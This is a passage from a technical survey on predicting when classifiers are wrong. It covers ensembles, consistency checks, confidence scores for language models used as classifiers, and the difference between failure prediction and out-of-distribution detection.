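The malignant lesion in the last example had features typical of benign lesions, so no score computed from those features could reveal the error. A second network trained from different random initial weights would compute different features and might classify the lesion as malignant. When two networks give the same image different labels, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct, because both networks can make the same mistake.

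Suppose two networks classify lesions as benign or malignant, and each is right 90% of the time. How well their agreement predicts a correct answer depends on how often both are wrong about the same lesion.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 10% (identical errors) | never | 10% |

Real models make correlated errors, which puts them far from the first row. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found such correlations among image classifiers and among text classifiers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If two models were both wrong and had chosen among those options at random, they would pick the same one a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often than that, and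 more accurate models shared more of their errors.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote may have done badly partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones. But if the errors had been independent, a majority of 15 fairly accurate models would have been right on nearly every question.

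### Deep ensembles and mutual information

A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. The usual version averages their softmax outputs,

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

predicts the class with the largest average, and uses that average as the confidence score. Training, storage and running costs all rise $M$-fold.

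The average hides whether the members disagree or share the same doubt. Three quantities separate the two cases. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged output, expected entropy is the average of the members' own entropies, and mutual information is the difference:

$$\text{MI} = H[\bar{p}] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p^{(m)}]$$

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes mutual information as how much we expect uncertainty about the prediction to drop if we learn which model is right. The following example uses three lesions and an ensemble of two networks.

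| Lesion | Benign probability, by network | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.95 and 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Mutual information singles out the disputed lesion, where more training data might resolve the disagreement. As a confidence score, however, it doesn't distinguish the clear lesion from the ambiguous one. If the averages are accurate, the prediction is wrong 5% of the time on the clear lesion and 40% of the time on the ambiguous one.

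The defect shows up in practice. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same ensemble's predictions on CIFAR-100 by averaged MSP and by mutual information. AURC was 0.028 with averaged MSP and 0.034 with mutual information, and accuracy at 80% coverage was 94.2% and 92.4%, respectively. These figures come from a single run, but the predictions were identical, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking.

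Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow. Kirsch trained simple networks of increasing width on handwritten digits and found that mutual information fell while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, so several wide networks resemble several large ensembles, whose averages are nearly alike. Lower mutual information doesn't necessarily rank inputs less well. In the digit experiment, the wider networks were slightly better at detecting images from outside the training data.

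### Better ranking or better answers?

Rabanser and Papernot's results for ensembles do not show how much of the gain came from better ranking and how much from better answers.

Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, separated the two. They pair a large network with a much smaller "sidekick" and add the logits with two weights learned on validation images:

$$z_{\text{duo}} = w_{\text{large}}\, z_{\text{large}} + w_{\text{small}}\, z_{\text{small}}$$

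In one variant, the large network makes the prediction and the duo supplies only the confidence. In the toy skin image example, the large network's logits are (2.0, 0.5). If the sidekick's logits are (0, 1) and the two networks are weighted by 0.8 and 0.4, the combined logits are (1.6, 0.8). The prediction is still benign, but its confidence falls from 0.82 to 0.69.

This variant raised failure AUROC about as much as the full duo did, on photographs of everyday objects and of wildlife. It also nearly always matched the full duo on the share of images a system can accept while staying 98% accurate. A second model can therefore improve the ranking even when it changes no answers, and it need not be a good classifier. In the full duo, a sidekick that adds 10% to 20% to the computation was enough to improve accuracy consistently as well.

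### Do ensembles still help large pretrained classifiers?

Most classifiers are now large pretrained networks fine-tuned on a smaller dataset. Copies that start from the same pretrained weights tend to end up close together, which leaves less disagreement to use. Zhou and colleagues cite this as one reason deep ensembles help less in this setting than when their members are trained from scratch. Earlier papers had already raised doubts about ensembles. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that one larger network could reproduce an ensemble's benefits, and *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) found smaller gains once each member could fit its training data perfectly.

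Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on four datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, with four members in each ensemble.

| Method | Flowers102 | CIFAR-100 | Textures | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 86.3 | 82.1 | 60.2 | 81.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.6 | 78.6 | 53.1 | 25.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5 | 85.4 | 65.4 | 89.2 |
| Single network, singular values only | 91.8 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 87.2 |
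| Singular value ensemble | 95.4 | 85.6 | 79.5 | 90.1 |

The method in the fourth row changes the model less than ordinary fine-tuning does. It splits each weight matrix into directions and their strengths, called singular values, then keeps the directions fixed and trains little besides the strengths. Each member of the ensemble in the last row has its own set of singular values.

Deep ensembles raise accuracy, but on the three small datasets, changing how a single network was fine-tuned raised it about as much or far more. The deep ensemble clearly beat the better-tuned single network only on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. On language tasks, the gains were about one percentage point, from 92.5% to 93.2% for BERT on film-review sentiment and from 84.7% to 85.8% for LLaMA-2-7B on science questions.

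Singular value ensembles save memory but not time. An ensemble of eight members added 1% to BERT's parameters, compared with 700% for a deep ensemble, but still needed eight passes per input. On CIFAR-100, both kinds of ensemble had an AURC of 0.028. That comparison has no single-network baseline, so it doesn't show how much either ensemble improved failure prediction.

The duo results are better evidence on that point, and they suggest choosing a second model with a different architecture or different pretraining rather than another copy of the first. The least diverse ensembles gain almost nothing. When Kalita and Singh trained five last layers on the same frozen features, failure AUROC rose from 0.851 to 0.854.

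### Dropout, checkpoints and altered copies

Three cheaper methods get several predictions out of one training run.

| Method | Networks to train | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | often 10 |
| Checkpoint disagreement | 1, saving copies along the way | one per saved copy |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 | one per altered image |

Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off, averages the outputs, and uses the same scores as an ensemble. It works poorly with pretrained transformers. In the accuracy table, it is below the single network on every dataset, and its accuracy collapsed on Pets, where training lasted only about 200 steps. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 84.9%, but the method did not harm LLaMA's (85.0% against 84.7%). An operator could take the prediction from the complete network and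 use the random passes only for the score, which would avoid any accuracy loss caused by the random passes.

Checkpoint disagreement uses copies of the network saved during training. The method in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* measures how often their labels for an image differ from the final network's label, giving more weight to later disagreements. A lesion whose label was still changing near the end of training gets a low score. The correctness ranking loss uses a similar history, but for training images. Checkpoint disagreement leaves the final network's predictions unchanged, so it can only improve how they are ranked. The thesis reports results that match or beat the best earlier methods. However, the saved copies come from a single training run, so they may all share a mistake that an independently trained network would avoid.

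With test-time augmentation, a detector can average the confidences over altered copies of the input, such as mirrored or shifted images, or count how many copies keep the label. Kalita and Singh tested both on 13 networks with pretrained features. Averaged confidence had a failure AUROC of 0.865, the same as MSP, while counting labels reached only 0.742. On 14 networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, averaging reached 0.939 and MSP 0.920. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of the probability, whereas counting labels ignores how confident each prediction was.

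### Why a label flips

Kalita and Singh also asked whether stability under small input changes helps predict correctness beyond what the ordinary output provides. They altered each image in six mild ways: a rotation of two degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of the six altered images that keep the original predicted class. Their consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the mean change in the top confidence. If five of the six images keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.89.

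An inequality explains when a label can flip. Let $a$ be the predicted class, $\gamma$ the margin between the top two logits, and $\Delta$ the vector of changes that an alteration makes to the logits. If class $b$ overtakes $a$, then

$$z_b + \Delta_b \geq z_a + \Delta_a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_b - \Delta_a \geq z_a - z_b \geq \gamma$$

The last step holds because no other class was closer to $a$ than the runner-up. The left side is at most $|\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$. For any two numbers, the square of the sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, which gives

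$$\gamma \;\leq\; |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b| \;\leq\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2} \;\leq\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

The toy skin image has logits (2.0, 0.5) and a margin of 1.5, so only a change to the logits of length 1.06 or more can flip the predicted class. The change (−0.75, +0.75) has that length and brings both logits to 1.25.

A flip therefore depends on the margin, which is already in the ordinary output, and on how the logits move. Consistency can add information only if the logits move differently for right and wrong predictions that start with the same logits. The inequality doesn't show whether they do, so Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and used the size of the movement to detect errors within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance, so the size of the movement adds almost nothing once the margin is known.

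### Results from 201 evaluations

The table gives average failure AUROC on unaltered data. An evaluation is one network and dataset with one random seed.

| Networks | Evaluations | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Trained directly on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
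| 13 pretrained networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score performed worse than MSP in every family. For the frozen convolutional networks, where only a new last layer was trained, the deficit was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. It also did not help with high-confidence errors, which matter most to an operator. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, the AUROC was 0.508 for label stability, 0.692 for the consistency score and 0.773 for the plain margin. Results were worse with stronger alterations to the inputs.

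Consistency helped when noise had corrupted the confidence. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blur was the most useful alteration, with an AUROC of 0.878 on its own against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. But on images that were already blurred, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin. A model that combined consistency with confidence gained only 0.002 on noisy images when it was trained on other kinds of corruption. To benefit from consistency, an operator would therefore need labelled noisy images, or at least to know that noise is the problem.

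The other exception is adversarial inputs. Kalita and Singh changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, in the direction that best pushes the network towards a wrong answer. The consistency score separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for MSP. MSP does worse than chance because the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it by also optimising for stability, which lowered the AUROC to 0.09 at a budget of 4/255. But only 6% of those attacks still changed the prediction, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. A stronger attack might both change the prediction and evade the check.

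### A certificate that the label will not flip

A more practical use of the inequality is to certify, from the ordinary output alone, that the predicted label would stay the same under the six alterations. The procedure needs no true labels.

1. Alter each of $n$ calibration images in the six ways and record $R$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest change in its logits.
2. Choose an acceptable risk $\beta$ and sort the values of $R$. The threshold is the value at position $(n+1)(1-\beta)$, rounded up. With 1,000 images and $\beta = 0.05$, that is the 951st smallest.
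3. Certify a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the chance that it gets a certificate and still flips is at most $\beta$, here 5%. This is because a certified image can flip only if its own $R$ is above the threshold, which happens at most 5% of the time. The 5% is a share of all images, not of certified images alone. If 23% of images get a certificate, the limit would in principle allow more than a fifth of those to flip.

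In practice, flips were much rarer. Across 84 evaluations at $\beta = 0.05$, the method certified 23.2% of images, and 0.02% of all images were both certified and flipped. The share certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

A certificate guarantees that small input changes will not flip a prediction, but it does not take the true label into account, so a certified prediction can still be wrong. Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time and the rest 82.6%, because a certificate requires a large margin and predictions with large margins are usually right.

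A network's labels can be stable under small input changes even when many of them are wrong. On a four-class set of retinal scans, one frozen network was right on 62.9% of test images, yet 91.3% of its labels stayed the same when the images were altered. It recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen, small deposits under the retina, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers. Scans showing drusen made up 8% of the training images and a quarter of the test images. Adjusting the outputs of all the retinal networks for this difference raised the share of drusen scans they recognised from 14% to 53%.

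Kalita and Singh then produced the same failure deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from a CIFAR-10 training set. The network recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, and 82% of the labels it gave them stayed the same under the alterations.

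## Language models used as classifiers

Many deployed classifiers are now language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An operator writes a prompt containing instructions, a list of labels and the text to classify, and the model generates one of the labels. Moderation, grading and triage can work this way. For example, a clinic might use one to sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine".

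Some operators fine-tune the model and add a last layer with one output per label, as *CLSGen* (2026) does. The result is an ordinary classifier, so the scores from the earlier sections apply unchanged. A prompted model has no such layer. Its softmax covers a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens rather than just the labels, so the operator has to construct a confidence score.

### Probability of the label tokens

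The closest equivalent of MSP restricts the softmax to the label list $L$ and takes the largest result:

$$P(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_l}}{\sum_{l' \in L} e^{z_{l'}}}$$

Here $z_l$ is the logit of label $l$'s token at the position where the label begins. "Urgent" with and without a leading space can be different tokens, so *TabSHAP* (2026) sums the probabilities of such variants before normalizing. If labels have several tokens, multiplying the token probabilities puts long labels at a disadvantage. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) corrects this by normalizing for length.

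The wording of the labels also matters. Suppose the clinic tries two prompts that differ only in whether the first label is "urgent" or "emergency". One patient reports chest pain and another will run out of pills tomorrow. The probabilities are made up.

| Message | Labels | First label | "routine" | All other tokens | Normalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | urgent / routine | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
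| Chest pain | emergency / routine | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Pills | urgent / routine | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Pills | emergency / routine | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The model chooses the first label every time, so the clinic's decisions are the same under both prompts, but the confidence ranking changes. With a threshold of 0.88, the clinic would accept only the pills message under one prompt and only the chest pain message under the other.

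Normalizing discards the "all other tokens" column, which may include synonyms of a label. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, argue that this inflates confidence. Their method takes the 50 most likely tokens and credits each one to the labels it resembles. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, it cut the calibration error of Qwen-3-1.7B from 0.574 to 0.069. They tested only two small models and used AUROC to measure classification quality, so the method's effect on failure ranking is unknown.

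Another correction, contextual calibration, estimates the model's bias towards a label by classifying empty inputs. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) uses "N/A", a mask token and an empty string. If the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.70 on such inputs, dividing the odds for the chest pain message by the odds for an empty input lowers the model's confidence from 0.86 to 0.72. With two labels, the correction shifts every message's log-odds by the same amount. It can't change the confidence ranking of messages that are labelled "urgent" both before and after, so it would not settle which row of the table to believe.

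### Stated confidence and agreement

The operator can also ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with the label. This works with any interface, but the scores cluster on a few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B produced only eight different values on 872 film-review sentences, and more than half were exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the predictions gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

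The proposed remedy calculates an expected score from the probabilities of the digits. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the score is 86 + 4.5 = 90.5 instead of 95. With this score, 98% accuracy required rejecting only 28.1% of cases. But the method needs token probabilities, which the operator often can't access.

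Agreement can be measured without probabilities. The operator runs the prompt $n$ times with random sampling, and the score is the share of runs that give the chosen label. Rewording the prompt between runs also tests whether the answer depends on the wording. If the label for the pills message in the clinic's table stayed the same in every run, both versions would show full agreement, even though the confidence ranged from 0.58 to 0.90.

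Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the scores on four datasets: film-review sentiment with two labels, film-review sentiment with five labels, question topics, and the relevance of products to searches. The table gives average failure AUROC, with and without a reasoning step before the answer. It also gives the compute each score requires for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, relative to generating the label alone.

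| Score | Qwen3-32B: direct / reasoning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: direct / reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-token probability | 0.623 / 0.529 | not available | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 / 0.659 | 0.691 / 0.707 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence for the two best labels | 0.689 / 0.682 | 0.710 / 0.732 | 2.3 |
| Mean of four stated confidences | 0.678 / 0.688 | 0.705 / 0.719 | 6.8 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 / 0.622 | 0.579 / 0.569 | 4.0 |

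None of these scores works well. Asking for the two best labels, each with a confidence, offers the best tradeoff between performance and compute here. It matches or beats four separate stated confidences in three of the four columns and uses about a third of the compute. Agreement does badly partly because four samples allow few distinct scores.

Those ties can also distort the evaluation. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, where higher is better. For Qwen3-32B, agreement ranked first of five scores (0.808) with straight lines between the points and last (0.683) with steps. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy, where the system rejects everything. If 80% of predictions tie at the top score and 70% of those are right, a straight line to that endpoint adds 0.8 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.12 to the area. That gain is fictitious, because rejecting some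 of the tied predictions at random would leave accuracy at 70%.

The advantage of stated confidence over token probability is less certain than it appears in the table, because the two were measured with different prompts. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers fixed and changed only the text before them, using five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on question-answering datasets. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured under the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence fell between the two, at 0.702. The questions had short free answers rather than fixed labels, but the finding also applies to classification, where the probability should be measured under the prompt that produced the label.

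A language model's stated confidence works poorly when few false alarms are tolerable. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) studied safety and hallucination classification and found that when the threshold on stated confidence was set to allow 1% false positives, it caught only 10% of the actual positives on average, and none on several datasets. Token probabilities did better.

### What preference training and reasoning change

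Ordinary pretraining gives a language model a reason to match frequencies. If people would call a certain kind of message urgent 70% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "urgent" 0.70. Preference training instead rewards outputs that people prefer. If the reward is 1 for agreeing with a person and 0 otherwise, a model that answers "urgent" with probability $p$ expects

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

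which is highest at $p = 1$. A penalty for moving far from the original model usually stops training short of that. Badhe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that preference training does make output distributions more peaked. If it sharpened every output equally, like a lower temperature, the ranking of a two-label classifier would survive, but there is no guarantee that it does.

A different problem arises when the model reasons before giving a label. The label's probability then measures how well the label fits the reasoning, much more than how likely the label is to be right. If the model writes several sentences about a message and concludes that it is urgent, the next token is almost certain to be "urgent", whether or not the reasoning was sound.

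Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this on vision-language models in *The Cost of Reasoning*. Only one of their datasets, photographs of cat and dog breeds, is a pure classification task. The table gives prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. The self-check score is the normalized probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct.

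| Score | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Self-check | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

Reasoning also lowered accuracy slightly, from 79.3% to 76.2% with the prompt and 77.2% with the trained version. Agreement was robust to reasoning on Welch and colleagues' three question-answering datasets but lost half its value on the breeds, so their conclusion that it is robust doesn't extend safely to classifiers.

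Their evidence for the cause is better. On open questions about images, they blanked out the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning and recomputed its probability. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. An operator who wants to use token probabilities should therefore compare them with and without reasoning before assuming that a prompt that improves accuracy also improves error detection.

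Many operators cannot get token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues could not get them for Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, so they had to rely on stated confidence and agreement. Access varies by model and interface, and other researchers obtained probabilities from GPT and Gemini models.

### Error predictors for text classifiers

Operators with labelled examples can train a second model to predict the classifier's errors, as ViLU does for image classifiers. If the classifier is an open-weight language model, the second model can use its internal activations as input. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations just after the answer explain part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't. This makes them a promising input, but activations that predict a model's stated confidence may not predict its errors.

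*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) predicts a language model's errors from its outputs alone. The predictor, a regularized linear model, combines token probabilities, stated confidence and two extra labels that the language model can give when the evidence or the policy is unclear. On OpenAI's text moderation dataset, it had a higher failure AUROC than the best single token-probability score for all seven language models tested. Failure AUROC rose from 83.6% to 93.5% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 90.5% to 90.6% for GPT-4o.

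On 1,500 videos in 12 languages, however, the predictor improved AUROC for only three of nine models, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it lowered AUROC from 75.2% to 68.3%. The test set had only 45 errors per model, and the predictor had about 800 training examples, compared with 3,500 for text. The cause seems to be the usual shortage of errors. Bachar and colleagues trained a new predictor for each dataset, so the result doesn't test distribution shift.

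The reported cost savings are also doubtful. For GPT-4o-mini on text, the reported cost is $38 with the predictor and $127 when accepting every answer. But the formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it leaves that error out of the cost of accepted errors and then also subtracts its cost from the total. A review is priced at about 64% of the cost of an error, so it saves money only when the answer is more than 64% likely to be wrong. The reported figures imply that roughly 100 of the 148 referred answers were wrong. If each saving is counted once, the total is about $120, only slightly less than accepting every answer, though still much less than referring answers by MSP.

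Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, predict errors before the model answers, from how surprising the input is to it. The surprisal of token $t_i$ is

$$-\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A small classifier takes the mean and maximum of this and related measures over the sentence, or over the phrase in question. The task was to decide whether an expression is literal or figurative, on five datasets, with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

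The paper reports F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers flagged. For Llama-3.2-1B on one dataset of figurative nouns, the method and every baseline had an F1 of 98.9%. A detector that flags everything gets that score if about 98% of the answers are wrong. With the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the best F1 on idioms was 27.6%, using features from phrases that people had marked in advance. The baselines scored zero, but none of them used the probability of the chosen label, so it isn't clear whether the input features add anything to that probability. The method also needs token probabilities for the prompt, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

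Evidence on newer models is thin. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) includes GPT-5.2, but only to break scientific claims into parts, which a separate model checks against the evidence. Withholding the least confident 20% of answers lowered the error rate on the SciFact claims from 60.5% to 50.6%. But without the evidence check, the system always defaulted to "not enough information" and scored 100%, which implies that every test claim had the same label. On biomedical questions with yes, no or maybe answers, withholding 20% did not lower the error rate.

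### Training for selective prediction

Luo and colleagues' method, introduced earlier, trains the language model itself with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. The model answers each question in a batch many times, stating its confidence each time, and the method ranks all 1,536 answers by confidence. Each answer's reward is the AURC weight for its rank if the answer is right, and minus that weight if it is wrong.

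In a pool of four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for an error is about eight times as large for the most confident answer as for the least confident. AURC alone would not reward right answers, so Luo and colleagues added a positive reward to teach the model to raise its confidence when it is right. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $2p-1$ times the weight, so higher confidence raises the expected reward only when $p$ exceeds one half.

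They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several facts, and tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets. The last column covers questions from the training domain that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong.

| Training reward | AURC, similar questions | AURC, other datasets | Mean confidence: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.60 | 0.44 | not reported |
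| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.45 / 0.39 |
| AURC weights | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.89 / 0.52 |

Rewarding correctness alone left the model almost equally confident in right and wrong answers. With the AURC reward, its confidence separated the two. Accuracy at full coverage was similar, so most of the improvement came from better ranking of answers by confidence. The advantage persisted on the other datasets, the most encouraging result here for shifted data. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. However, both models are small and older, and most of the tasks called for free-form answers rather than a choice from a list of labels.

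The medical exam described earlier is multiple-choice, so it is closer to classification. With thresholds chosen on separate questions, the model trained with AURC weights met the 75% accuracy target, and the model trained for calibration missed it with 72%. But the first model accepted only about 38 of the 1,273 test questions and the second only about 18, so one more right answer among those 18 would have brought the second model up to the target.

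## Misclassified inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

Several of the scores in the earlier comparisons, including energy and nearest-neighbour distance, were designed to find unusual inputs rather than wrong answers. A score that gets better at finding one can get worse at finding the other.

### Two labels, four combinations

Jaeger and colleagues contrast the failure label with an outlier label, which marks whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. They use the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. Combining the two labels gives four cases.

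| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | an ape of a familiar breed, labelled "ape" | an ape of a familiar breed, labelled "bear" |
| Unusual input | an ape of a breed missing from training, labelled "ape" | an ape of a missing breed, labelled "bear"; a meerkat or a house number, whatever the label |

A failure predictor should reject misclassified inputs (the right-hand column), and an OOD detector should reject unfamiliar inputs (the bottom row). They disagree about the familiar ape labelled "bear", which only the failure predictor should reject, and the unfamiliar ape labelled "ape", which only the OOD detector should reject. If the only unfamiliar inputs are from new classes, such as meerkats, the second disagreement disappears, because no available label is correct and both methods should reject them.

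Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 images, 20 of which are out-of-distribution (OOD). It classifies 72 of the 80 in-distribution images and 12 of the 20 OOD images correctly. A perfect OOD detector would reject all 20 OOD images, removing 8 of the 16 errors but also 12 correct answers.

### The argument for scoring detectors on errors

Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers should test such detectors with the failure label. Their argument has four premises:

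1. The purpose of the detector is to stop a particular classifier's wrong answers from getting through. Most OOD detection papers that involve a classifier give this as their purpose.
2. A test should measure the stated purpose directly if it can.
3. It can, because anyone with a labelled test set can compare the classifier's answers with the true classes.
4. The outlier label is a poor substitute for the failure label.

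*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) independently makes the same argument and provides evidence for the fourth premise. One problem is that "unusual" has no clear boundary. In the paper's experiment, brightening CIFAR-10 images in three steps reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. If images from the first step count as out-of-distribution, a perfect OOD detector will discard the network's predictions on all of them, even though about 80% are correct.

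They also simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 combinations of ordinary and unusual images, using two networks for each combination. Even when the unusual images all belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests. It did worse with altered images and adversarial attacks.

The 7% figure depends heavily on the ratio of ordinary to new-class images. With 10,000 ordinary images classified at 93.7% accuracy and 10,000 new-class images, a perfect OOD detector would miss 630 of 10,630 errors, or 6%. With only 500 new-class images, it would miss 630 of 1,130, or 56%. If a system receives few new-class images, an OOD detector therefore catches a much smaller share of its errors than a test with equal numbers of each suggests.

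The choice of label also affected which of six real detectors looked best. A detector called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD inputs. When Guérin and colleagues fitted its boxes only to training images that the network classified correctly, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Leaving out the misclassified images makes sense for finding errors, but not for describing the training data.

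The argument is convincing when its first premise holds. As Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't apply to anomaly detection without a classifier. An operator may also care about unusual inputs for reasons other than the errors they cause.

### The case for a separate check

One such reason is that an unfamiliar input may call for a different response. A dermatologist can assess a borderline mole, but a burn needs different care, and a sudden run of unfamiliar images may mean that a camera is broken. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, recommend complementary monitors for similar reasons. Their application is a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the conditions the system was designed for, another looks for inputs unlike the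 training data, and a third looks for signs that the model itself is failing.

Another reason is that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck, which the failure label would count as a success. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the network's internal features lack the content its output normally relies on, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident.

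But a classifier that relies on luck will also make errors once there are enough similar inputs. If the ape-or-bear classifier guesses on unfamiliar breeds, it will get about half of them wrong, and a test based on errors will penalise a score that rates those guesses as reliable. The objection is stronger for rare kinds of input, because the test set may contain one lucky answer and no errors.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) also argue for separating the two problems, but they start from out-of-distribution detection. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty about which label to choose is a poor guide to whether an input belongs to the training distribution. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the network's prediction uncertain. Scores based on its output separated these photographs from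 images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Scores based on the network's features can also fail. Training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks does little to make it learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, and Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537 on such a network.

One of their language examples shows why OOD detection and failure prediction need to be evaluated separately. They trained a model on MultiNLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The confidence threshold that accepted 95% of MultiNLI examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. This is a clear failure of OOD detection, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of the accepted answers may be right, and accepting those would be correct for failure prediction.

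Training for OOD detection can also make the classifier less accurate. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to make uncertain predictions on OOD images, its accuracy on altered images of the classes it was trained on fell by more than 10%.

### How better OOD detection can mean worse failure prediction

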